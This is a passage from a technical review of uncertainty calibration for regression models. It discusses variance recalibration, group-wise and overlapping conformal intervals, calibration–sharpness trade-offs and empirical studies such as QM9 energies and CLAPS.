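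Busk and colleagues trained an ensemble of five networks to predict the energies of molecules in QM9 and fitted f on 10,000 held-out molecules. The ensemble was underconfident. Averaging five networks reduces the error, while the ensemble's variance is the networks' average predicted variance plus the disagreement between them. The correction reduced the variances to 30% of their original size on average, and the ENCE on 13,885 test molecules was 4.8%.

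Busk and colleagues also tested on PC9, a more diverse collection of molecules than QM9, after calibrating on molecules found in both. The ENCE was only 2.2%, but the predicted quantiles fitted the outcomes much worse than on QM9, with a sum of squared gaps of 0.41 instead of 0.10. They attribute this to non-Gaussian errors.

### Learning the distribution of outcomes for each forecast

Kuleshov and Deshpande aim for distribution calibration, which corrects a forecast's shape as well as its variance. They argue that the ideal correction replaces a forecast F with the distribution of outcomes among all inputs that received F. A Gaussian forecast is only two numbers, so learning this distribution is a low-dimensional problem, even if the input is an image with thousands of pixels.

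They describe each forecast by nine of its quantiles, from the 10% to the 90% quantile. A small neural network takes these nine numbers and a level τ and outputs an estimate q of the τ-quantile of the outcome. They train it on the calibration set with the check score, which is τ(y − q) if the outcome y lies above q and (1 − τ)(q − y) if it lies below. On average, the true τ-quantile gives the lowest score.

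The method guarantees that the calibration error goes to zero as the calibration set grows, and that the proper score ends up no worse than the original model's. This assumes that the network learns the distribution of outcomes for each forecast. Unlike conformal prediction, the method has no bound that holds for any calibration set size regardless of how well the network learns.

Kuleshov and Deshpande compared the method with quantile recalibration on eight data sets and three kinds of model, holding out at most 500 points for the correction. The method's check score, averaged over nine levels, was lower than that of quantile recalibration in 21 of the 24 cases, equal in one and higher in two. Most of the differences were small. The largest was for a linear model of yacht data, where the method reduced the score from 2.43 to 0.35 and quantile recalibration reduced it to 2.37. The method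 also reduced the mean absolute error from 6.17 to 0.90, so the network must have corrected the predicted mean as well, probably by replacing the model's straight line with a curve. The check score also falls when predictions become more accurate, so it is not clear how much of the improvement came from better calibration.

Methods that use only the forecast apply the same correction to a clear scan and a blurred one if their forecasts are the same. To correct them differently, a method must use the input itself.

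### Does scaling by input features help?

Pernot tested this on the QM9 energies, using uncorrected predictions from Busk and colleagues. He fitted the factors on 10,000 molecules and checked them on 13,885 others. He tried bins of σ, bins of molecular mass, a grid of σ and mass, and groups of molecules with the same numbers of oxygen and nitrogen atoms.

To compute his score, he sorts the test molecules by some variable, divides them into 100 bins, takes the logarithm of the mean of z² in each bin, and averages the absolute values of these logarithms. Half the score is roughly the relative error in σ, so a score of 0.30 means that σ is typically off by about 15%. The table gives the scores for sorting by σ, by mass, and by the fraction of heteroatoms (atoms other than carbon and hydrogen).

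| Correction | Sorted by σ | Sorted by mass | Sorted by heteroatoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 1.27 | 1.27 |
| Isotonic regression on σ² | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| 40 bins of σ | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| 80 bins of mass | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Grid of 20 × 20 bins, σ and mass | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 23 groups by oxygen and nitrogen | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Simulated calibrated model | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

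Most of the improvement over the first row comes from correcting the average size of σ. Using forty bins of σ did no better than isotonic regression. It came fairly close to calibration among inputs with equal σ, but left σ off by about 15% across molecular masses.

Sorting molecules by mass into 80 bins gave a score of 0.14 on the calibration molecules but 0.40 on the test molecules, worse than the methods that ignore mass. Each bin held only 125 molecules, so even with Gaussian errors, chance alone would put the mean of z² off by 13%. But mass bins of 500 molecules also did worse than binning by σ (0.35 against 0.31), so small bins can't be the whole explanation. A few very large errors may have determined the factors for entire bins.

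The grid of σ and mass, which had 400 cells of 25 molecules each, had the best scores across mass and heteroatoms. However, it left the mean of z² over the whole test set off by roughly 17%, and it scored worse overall than isotonic regression.

Pernot concludes that simple corrections after training are unlikely to make σ reliable both among predictions with equal σ and across input features, and suggests changing the training instead. The evidence comes from one data set and two crude descriptions of a molecule. The grid's results suggest that a much larger calibration set could do better, but 10,000 held-out points is more than most users have.

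### Separate conformal quantiles for named groups

A user who cares about a few particular groups can compute a conformal multiplier for each one, using only the calibration points in that group. Each new point then gets its group's multiplier. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that coverage is at least 1 − α in every group. If all the points are exchangeable, those in one group are exchangeable among themselves, so the rank argument applies within the group. Unlike bin-wise scaling, this method doesn't assume a Gaussian shape. The groups can also be ranges of σ, which gives a conformal version of bin-wise scaling.

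In the 19-point example, suppose again that the ten points in odd-numbered places come from machine A and the other nine from machine B. For 90% intervals, the rank is ⌈0.9 × 11⌉ = 10 for machine A and ⌈0.9 × 10⌉ = 9 for machine B. Both ranks select the largest value in their group, so the multipliers are 5.0 and 3.4. The 95% intervals are infinite for both machines because a finite interval requires at least 19 points in the group.

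Dividing the data also makes the coverage less certain. If 990 calibration points form ten equal groups, the coverage in each group has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, compared with about 1 point for a single multiplier from all 990. As with the model, the user must choose the groups before looking at the calibration outcomes.

Groups can also depend on the outcome, in a version called Mondrian conformal prediction. This could help with Lauer's joint forces, where the intervals covered the highest third of peak forces less often than the rest. The method tests each candidate y against the calibration points in y's own group. Suppose the multiplier is 1.7 for bone ages below 120 months and 3.0 for those above. A child with a predicted bone age of 118 months and a σ of 8 then gets an interval of 104.4 to 142 months. With the same σ, a prediction of 100 months gives two separate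 intervals, 86.4 to 113.6 months and 120 to 124 months, which is correct but hard to explain to a parent.

### Overlapping groups

A child can belong to several groups at once, such as boys and children with blurred scans. Barber and colleagues compute a multiplier for every group that contains x and enough calibration points, and use the largest. This guarantees coverage in every listed group that makes up at least a share δ of the population. The list always includes the whole population, so the multiplier is never much smaller than the ordinary conformal one. In the scan example, blurred scans would get 3.29σ, but clear scans would keep 2.56σ and 100% coverage. Overall, the intervals would be 14% wider than with one multiplier, whereas separate multipliers for blurred and clear scans make them 20% narrower.

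The method works for any list of groups, even an infinite one, but its intervals may be very wide. Barber and colleagues measure the richness of a list by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that the groups can divide in every possible way. The list of all balls in a space of d inputs, which represent "patients similar to this one", has VC dimension d + 1. If the VC dimension is well below δm/log²m, the intervals are nearly as short as the best ones of this kind. With m = 1,000 calibration points and δ = 0.1, δm/log²m is about 2, so the theorem guarantees little for data sets this small, although it involves an unspecified constant.

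For balls in at least 2n + 1 dimensions, where n counts all the labelled data, no method that relies only on exchangeability can improve on the wide intervals from the subgroup theorem. An image of 200 × 200 pixels has 40,000 inputs, so if we treat the pixels as continuous, this limit applies to any data set with fewer than 20,000 labelled images. To get narrower intervals for "similar patients" with such a method, we would have to define similarity by a few chosen features.

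### Limiting the typical size of local errors

Marginal coverage limits the average miss rate across inputs to α, while coverage at every x would limit the largest to α. Lee and Ren (2025), in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*, choose a goal in between, that the root mean square of the miss rates is at most α. This limits how much the miss rate can vary between inputs, because large miss rates count more heavily in a root mean square and good coverage elsewhere can't fully make up for them.

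The data contain only one outcome for each input, so the method can't estimate the miss rate at a single x or its square. Lee and Ren instead use local averages that give nearby inputs more weight. They draw random locations and assign two calibration points to each. If the two points are independent, the probability that both miss, weighted by their closeness to the location, is the square of the local miss rate. The method raises the threshold for the conformal score until the weighted share of pairs in which both points miss, plus a small correction, is at most α². The guarantee is exact for any sample size and any distribution, apart from a small approximation in how the weights are normalised.

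For α = 0.1, at most a quarter of locations can have a local miss rate of 20% or more, because (0.1/0.2)² = 0.25. A guarantee on the average miss rate alone would allow up to half.

The method still uses one threshold for all inputs. In the scan example, if each local average contained only one kind of scan, the multiplier would rise from 2.56 to 2.94. Coverage of blurred scans would rise from 80% to 86%, but clear scans would get even wider intervals, which they don't need. The method can't narrow one group's intervals while widening the other's unless the score already does so.

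Simulations by Lee and Ren show the same pattern. In one, the input is uniform between 0 and 10, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 for inputs below 8 and 5 for inputs above 8. Ordinary conformal prediction with the absolute residual covered too few outcomes at some inputs, probably those above 8. Even with a perfectly learned mean, an 80% interval of constant width would contain 93% of outcomes for inputs below 8 and only 28% for inputs above 8. The new method lowered the miss rates at most inputs by making all intervals wider. With a score based on predicted quantiles, which adapts to the noise, both methods gave similar intervals and good coverage at all inputs.

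Another simulation used ten input variables, each between 0 and 5, and local averages with bandwidths of 5, 10 and 15. The root mean square of the local miss rates was close to its target, and the root mean square of the miss rates at single inputs was approximately right too. But these averages are hardly local. At a bandwidth of 15, even a pair of inputs at opposite corners of the space gets 57% of the maximum weight, so the guarantee is little stronger than marginal coverage. Smaller bandwidths would strengthen it, but in ten dimensions few pairs of calibration points would then lie close to the same location.

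## What calibration costs in interval width

Recalibration widens an overconfident model's intervals, roughly doubling them on the 19 calibration points. It narrows the intervals of an underconfident model. Busk and colleagues' correction reduced the variances of their molecular ensemble to 30% of the original on average, so a typical interval became a little over half as wide.

Extra width is worth having if the model was overconfident. Suppose the errors are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 and the model predicts σ = 0.5. Its 90% intervals are 1.64 wide and contain 59% of outcomes. Doubling σ widens them to 3.29 but reduces the interval score's average penalty for misses from 4.62 to 0.84, so the average score improves from 6.27 to 4.13.

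### Width changes, information does not

All three recalibration methods multiply every width at a given level by the same number, so the information in σ stays as it was. Pohle (2020), in *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle*, gives a precise way to express this. The expected value of any proper score splits into three parts:

expected score = uncertainty − resolution + miscalibration

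Uncertainty is the score of a forecaster who always predicts the overall distribution of outcomes, so it does not depend on the model. Resolution is how much the best possible use of the forecasts would improve that score. Miscalibration is how much worse the score is when the forecasts are used as issued instead.

In a simulation by Gneiting and colleagues, the outcome is a standard Gaussian state m plus noise of variance 1. Suppose a forecaster sees m only through measurement noise of variance 0.5 and predicts the measured value. Under squared error, Pohle's formulas give an uncertainty of 2, a resolution of 0.67 and a miscalibration of 0.17, so the mean squared error is 2 − 0.67 + 0.17 = 1.5. Multiplying each prediction by 2/3 removes the miscalibration and lowers the error to 1.33. Lowering it further requires a better measurement of m.

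Multiplying every σ by one factor has the same limit. It relabels the forecasts one for one, so they stay equally informative about the outcomes and the resolution doesn't change. It also leaves the mean uncorrected, which can make the intervals wider. If the forecaster in the example issues a variance of 1, correcting only the variance gives 90% intervals 4.03 wide, while correcting the mean as well gives intervals 3.80 wide.

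Pohle also measured the three parts for real forecasts of the American economy, from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. The mean forecasts of inflation and growth showed no signs of miscalibration, so recalibration would not have helped. They were much worse one quarter ahead than for the current quarter, entirely because they had less resolution.

### Sharpness subject to calibration

Gneiting and colleagues' principle of maximising sharpness subject to calibration means choosing the sharpest forecast from those that are calibrated. Recalibration after training reverses this order. Training selects a model by its likelihood, and the correction then calibrates that model. The user accepts the resulting interval width without searching for a sharper calibrated model.

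Interval widths before the correction are therefore a poor basis for choosing a model. In the 19-point example, the 90% intervals are 3.29σ wide before conformal rescaling and 6.8σ wide after it. Another model with calibrated intervals 5σ wide would look less sharp than this one before the correction but be clearly sharper after it.

Gneiting and colleagues conjectured that maximising sharpness subject to calibration is equivalent to issuing ideal forecasts. A weaker version is that any sufficiently calibrated forecaster's distributions are at least as spread out as the ideal forecaster's. They proved the weaker version only for forecasters who issue the same distribution every time, and showed that probabilistic calibration is too weak a condition for it to hold in general.

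Their counterexample fits the two kinds of scan from the previous section. Errors have a standard deviation of 0.5σ on clear scans and 2σ on blurred ones, where σ is the single value the model predicted for every scan. Suppose a forecaster issues an equal mixture of two Gaussians for each scan, with standard deviations of σ and 2σ for a blurred scan and 0.5σ and σ for a clear one. The PIT is uniform over all scans, but the average variance is 1.56σ², lower than the ideal forecaster's 2.125σ². Quantile recalibration produces exactly these forecasts from a model that predicts a standard deviation twice as large for blurred scans as for clear ones, when the true ratio is four.

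Pal (2009), in *On a conjectured sharpness principle for probabilistic forecasting with calibration*, proved a weak form of the sharpness principle. According to Pohle, Tsyplakov proved the principle in 2011 for distribution-calibrated forecasts, but doubted its practical value because real forecasts are never perfectly calibrated in this sense. Pohle's decomposition avoids this problem because slight miscalibration only slightly worsens a forecast's score. Pohle also argues that forecasters may often have to accept some miscalibration to gain resolution.

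Whether one forecast is sharper than another can also depend on whether spread is measured by variance or entropy. *Early Warning with Calibrated and Sharper Probabilistic Forecasts* (2011) considers outcomes spread evenly between 0 and 1. The forecaster places half of the probability below 1/3 on one occasion and half below 2/3 on the next, and is probabilistically calibrated over the pair. These forecasts have a slightly larger variance than the ideal one (0.0856 against 0.0833) but a lower entropy.

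*Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2015) notes that not everyone accepts sharpness as a separate criterion. Sharpness remains a standard goal, though researchers have studied it less than calibration, according to *A Measure of Predictive Sharpness for Probabilistic Models* (2025).

### The shortest intervals with 90% coverage

If we know the error distribution of both kinds of scan, we can cover 90% of all outcomes with shorter intervals, on average, than by giving each kind its own 90% interval, with half-widths of 0.82σ and 3.29σ.

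Extending an interval by a small length δ at one end adds a probability of δ times the density of the outcome at that end. At the ends of the clear scans' 90% interval, the density is 0.206/σ, and at the ends of the blurred scans' it is 0.052/σ. Moving a little length from the blurred scans to the clear ones therefore gains four times as much coverage as it loses. We can then trim both intervals and still have 90% overall. This saving is available until the density is the same at all the ends, so the shortest intervals satisfy

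φ(u)/0.5 = φ(v)/2

where u and v are the half-widths for clear and blurred scans, each divided by its own error standard deviation. Taking logarithms gives u² = v² + 2 ln 4. Coverage of 90% over both kinds also requires (1 − Φ(u)) + (1 − Φ(v)) = 0.1. The solution is u = 2.16 and v = 1.375, which corresponds to half-widths of 1.08σ and 2.75σ.

These intervals contain 97% of outcomes for clear scans and 83% for blurred ones. Their average half-width is 1.91σ, and requiring 90% coverage for each kind of scan raises it by 7%, to 2.06σ. The table compares these intervals with conformal intervals from four models that differ only in how much larger their predicted standard deviation is for blurred scans. The calibration set is large, and lengths are in units of σ.

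| 90% intervals | Half-width, clear | Half-width, blurred | Average | Coverage, clear | Coverage, blurred | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model predicts the same for both | 2.56 | 2.56 | 2.56 | 100% | 80% | 7.02 |
| Twice as large for blurred | 1.31 | 2.61 | 1.96 | 99% | 81% | 5.73 |
| Four times (the truth) | 0.82 | 3.29 | 2.06 | 90% | 90% | 5.16 |
| Eight times | 0.65 | 5.23 | 2.94 | 81% | 99% | 6.39 |
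| Shortest possible | 1.08 | 2.75 | 1.91 | 97% | 83% | 5.43 |

Choosing among these models by average width at 90% marginal coverage would favor the one that underestimates the difference between the scans over the one that has it exactly right. The interval score is proper, so it is best for the correct model. Exaggerating the difference by a factor of two worsens the score more than understating it by the same factor, because the wide intervals for blurred scans grow faster than the narrow ones shrink. Ignoring the difference altogether gives the worst score in the table.

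Polson and Zantedeschi (2026) prove in *Bayes with No Shame* that a procedure can be optimal for interval length at a fixed marginal coverage without being optimal for expected loss, and vice versa.

The size of the conflict depends heavily on the level:

| Stated level | Coverage of shortest intervals, clear | Coverage, blurred | Extra width for equal coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 10% | 57% |
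| 90% | 97% | 83% | 7% |
| 99% | 99.6% | 98.4% | 3% |

At 50% coverage, the shortest intervals contain very few of the outcomes for blurred scans. Below about 45%, they contain none, because even the most likely outcome of a blurred scan has a lower density than the outcomes at the ends of the clear scans' interval.

Whether calibration and sharpness conflict thus depends on which kind of calibration one wants. The shortest intervals that achieve marginal coverage cover difficult inputs too rarely. Achieving coverage for each kind of scan requires slightly wider intervals and a σ that distinguishes the two kinds.

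### Calibration and accuracy on 57 data sets

Recalibration can also make forecasts worse on a proper score, and a large study by Dheur and Ben Taieb in 2023 measured how often it does. They used 57 public tabular data sets with up to 50,000 examples each and 3 to 3,611 input variables. On five random splits of each, with 15% of the examples for calibration, they trained three kinds of network:

- one that predicts a mixture of three Gaussians, trained on the NLL;
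- the same network trained on the CRPS;
- one that predicts 64 quantiles directly.

The 11 rejections of calibration mentioned in section 1 are for the mixture network trained on the NLL, at the 1% significance level. The paper also reports a p-value of zero for most data sets, which would imply rejection on most of them, so 11 may be too low.

They then compared corrections after training with penalties during training. The corrections were quantile recalibration for the mixture networks and conformalised quantile regression for the quantile network. Each penalty is a loss term that is large when the PIT values of the training data are far from uniform. One of them is a smooth version of the PCE.

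The corrections gave better calibration than the penalties for every kind of network (section 5), but they had a higher CRPS for both mixture networks. For the quantile network, conformalised quantile regression had better calibration and a lower CRPS than the penalties. Dheur and Ben Taieb conclude that corrections after training are preferable if probabilistic calibration is critical, and that penalties can offer a better compromise if the CRPS or NLL also matters. Combining a penalty with a correction did not significantly improve calibration, and it raised the CRPS and NLL.

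This result is partly due to how they set the penalties. For each data set, they chose the penalty strength with the lowest PCE among those that raised the validation CRPS by at most 10%. This rule excluded penalties that did more damage to the forecasts, but the corrections after training had no such limit. A user could add one by keeping the original forecasts whenever recalibration makes the validation CRPS much worse.

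Recalibration itself can also raise the CRPS for two reasons, one of which is noise in the estimated map. If the forecasts were already correct, replacing them with the observed frequencies from m calibration points would multiply the expected CRPS by 1 + 1/m, because the expected CRPS of a correct forecast F is ∫F(1 − F) and the variance of the observed frequency adds F(1 − F)/m to the integrand. The increase would be about 5% for the smallest data set, which has about 20 calibration points, and about 0.01% with 7,500 points, the most in the study.

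The other reason applies even with unlimited data. The PIT gives every input equal weight, whereas the CRPS has the units of the outcome and depends mostly on the noisy inputs. Suppose errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 on clear scans and 5 on blurred scans, and the model predicts 1 and 5. Exact quantile recalibration narrows all the forecasts because those for clear scans are too wide. The forecasts for blurred scans then become too narrow, and the average CRPS rises by 0.7%.

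Exact recalibration changes the NLL by the average of −log g(Z), where g is the density of the PIT values Z. This average is zero if the PIT is uniform and negative otherwise, so with enough data and a smooth map, recalibration can't make the NLL worse.

### Building recalibration into training

A penalty pushes the network's own forecasts towards calibration. In *Probabilistic Calibration by Design for Neural Network Regression*, Dheur and Ben Taieb instead make the recalibration map part of the model. At each training step, their method:

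1. computes the PIT values for the current batch of 512 training examples;
2. builds a smooth recalibration map from them;
3. adjusts the network to lower the NLL of the recalibrated forecasts.

For one example, the loss is

−log f(y | x) − log g(F(y | x))

where f is the network's density and g is the density of the batch's PIT values. The second term rewards a PIT that is far from uniform, which is the exact opposite of the penalty that Utpala and Rai proposed. The reversal makes sense because the map will correct the forecasts anyway. The network can be miscalibrated as long as it is miscalibrated in the same way everywhere, and it can concentrate on what the map can't supply, namely the differences between inputs.

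The batches are training data, so the method ends with ordinary quantile recalibration on a held-out set. On most of the same 57 data sets, it had a lower NLL than recalibration after ordinary training. It also beat an uncorrected network that used the calibration set as extra training data. All the recalibrated networks had about the same PCE, and the CRPS did not differ significantly between any of the methods.

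All the recalibrated networks were sharper than the uncorrected one, which Dheur and Ben Taieb take as a sign that the uncorrected network was underconfident. On these data, calibration did not widen the intervals on average. NLL improved most for networks that predict a single Gaussian, which most need a recalibration map because their shape is the most restricted. With mixtures of ten Gaussians, the improvement over the uncorrected network was no longer significant. Each training step took nearly twice as long for the small networks in the study, but the extra time doesn't grow with network size.

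A gain in NLL without a gain in CRPS may not mean better intervals, because a density can get a very good NLL on repeated values by having narrow spikes there. On 13 of the 57 data sets, the ten most frequent values make up more than half of the outcomes, and the method did especially well on these data sets.

Later work on classifiers does without a held-out set. In *Calibration in One Go*, Kalampalikis, Olmos and Valera (2026) train the network and its calibrator together as a leader-follower game, using only the usual classification loss and a separate learning rate for the calibrator. They found that the network's own last layer can serve as the calibrator and that it outperformed the leading existing calibrators. A regression model trained this way would still need held-out points for the conformal guarantee, because the rank argument fails for data used to train the model.

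### When conformal intervals approach the shortest possible

Lei and colleagues compare conformal intervals with those of two hypothetical forecasters they call oracles. The "super oracle" knows the true mean and the noise distribution at every input. The ordinary oracle has only the fitted mean μ(x) and the exact distribution of its errors.

They assume that the noise has the same distribution at every input, with a density that is symmetric about zero and does not increase away from it. The super oracle's interval is then the true mean plus or minus the same constant at every input. No interval with 90% coverage at every input is shorter, and none with 90% marginal coverage is shorter on average. The two goals conflict in the scan example only because the noise differs between inputs.

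Small errors in the predicted mean widen the intervals only slightly. The half-widths of the two oracles differ by at most a constant times the mean squared error of μ(x) as an estimate of the true mean. An interval that is slightly off centre loses some coverage at one end and gains nearly as much at the other, so the net loss is roughly proportional to the square of the error. If the noise and the errors in the mean are both Gaussian, errors 10% as large as the noise make the intervals 0.5% wider, and errors 30% as large make them 4.4% wider.

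As the data grow, split conformal intervals approach the ordinary oracle's width if the fitted mean converges to a fixed function, even a wrong one. If it converges to the true mean, the intervals approach the super oracle's in both width and position, and coverage approaches 90% at almost every input. These are large-sample results, whereas the coverage guarantee holds at any sample size.

With small samples, calibration by conformal prediction has a visible price when a classical method's assumptions hold. Lei and colleagues simulated 100 examples with 10 input variables and compared 90% intervals from the textbook formula for linear regression with conformal ones:

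| True relationship | Method | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Textbook formula | 90.0% | 3.48 |
| Linear | Full conformal | 90.4% | 3.53 |
| Linear | Split conformal | 90.5% | 3.84 |
| Nonlinear | Textbook formula | 93.3% | 8.71 |
| Nonlinear | Full conformal | 91.5% | 6.59 |
| Nonlinear | Split conformal | 89.8% | 7.38 |

In the linear case, the split method's intervals were 10% wider than the textbook ones, mainly because half of the data went to calibration. In the nonlinear case, they were 15% narrower. Lei and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, splitting the data several times and intersecting the resulting intervals gives a wider interval than a single split, since each interval in the intersection needs a higher level to keep the guarantee.

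When the noise varies between inputs, a score based on density can give the shortest intervals. Lei and colleagues mention that an estimate of the density of y given x can serve as the conformal score. The prediction set then contains all outcomes whose predicted density exceeds a common threshold, which is the equal-density rule from the scan example. With a correct σ, this rule would give blurred scans 83% coverage, so the normalised residual is the better choice for most users who care about individual patients. The density score also relies more on the model. For the 19 points, with σ alternating between 2 and 8 months as before, the 90% half-widths are 7.6 and 27.2 months with the density score and 6.8 and 27.2 months with the normalised residual.

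### How much a better σ saves

A σ that follows the real differences in spread between inputs narrows the intervals without changing the coverage guarantee. In the scan example, replacing a constant σ with the correct one reduces the average width by 20%. In *CLAPS*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) measured this reduction on eight public data sets and tested whether σ improves further when it includes the uncertainty from having few training examples near x.

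Their starting point is an ordinary Gaussian regression network with a learned variance σ²(x). Let h(x) be the list of numbers that the network's second-to-last layer computes for x, so that the predicted mean is a weighted sum of them. Limited data leave the weights uncertain, and a Gaussian approximation gives this uncertainty as a matrix

C = ( λI + Σ h(xᵢ)h(xᵢ)ᵀ / σ²(xᵢ) )⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix, the sum runs over the training examples and λ is a constant chosen on part of the training data. Noisy examples count less because of the division by σ²(xᵢ). The new variance is

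v(x) = σ²(x) + h(x)ᵀ C h(x)

The second term is large for inputs unlike the well-measured training examples, and shrinks as the number of such examples grows. Conformal rescaling then works as usual, with √v(x) in place of σ(x).

For each data set, they repeated the test with 20 random splits of at most 5,000 examples, of which 60% went to training, 20% to calibration and 20% to testing. The widths and interval scores below are relative to conformal rescaling with the learned σ alone:

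| 90% intervals | Coverage | Width | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned σ | 90.0% | 0 | 0 |
| CLAPS | 89.8% | −1.3% | −1.1% |
| Constant width | 90.2% | +16.8% | +25.5% |
| Conformalised quantile regression | 90.0% | +40.2% | +31.9% |

Most of the reduction in width comes from using a learned σ. The extra term in CLAPS narrows the intervals by only a further 1.3% (95% confidence interval 0.3% to 2.9%). It also lowers coverage by 0.15 percentage points, which would explain about a third of the narrowing if the residuals were Gaussian. The improvement in interval score is better evidence that the term helps, because that score penalizes misses. The poor result for quantile regression is specific to the networks in this test and is weak evidence about the method in general.

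The extra term matters most where training data are scarce. On the 20% of test points farthest from the training examples, CLAPS left the average width unchanged, raised coverage by 0.5 percentage points and improved the interval score by 1.8%. Kim and colleagues also simulated a region that was rare in the training data but common in the calibration and test data. Constant-width intervals contained 84% of outcomes there, while intervals from the learned σ and from CLAPS each contained 90%.

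In that simulation, CLAPS improved the overall interval score from 2.68 to 2.64. A method called CV+ reached 1.90 with intervals of nearly constant width. It divides the calibration set into five parts, trains five models, each on the training data plus four of the parts, and computes each model's residuals on the remaining part. Its models therefore learned from examples in the rare region, which the split methods had reserved for calibration. These extra examples reduced the models' errors, which narrowed the intervals far more than describing the errors better did.
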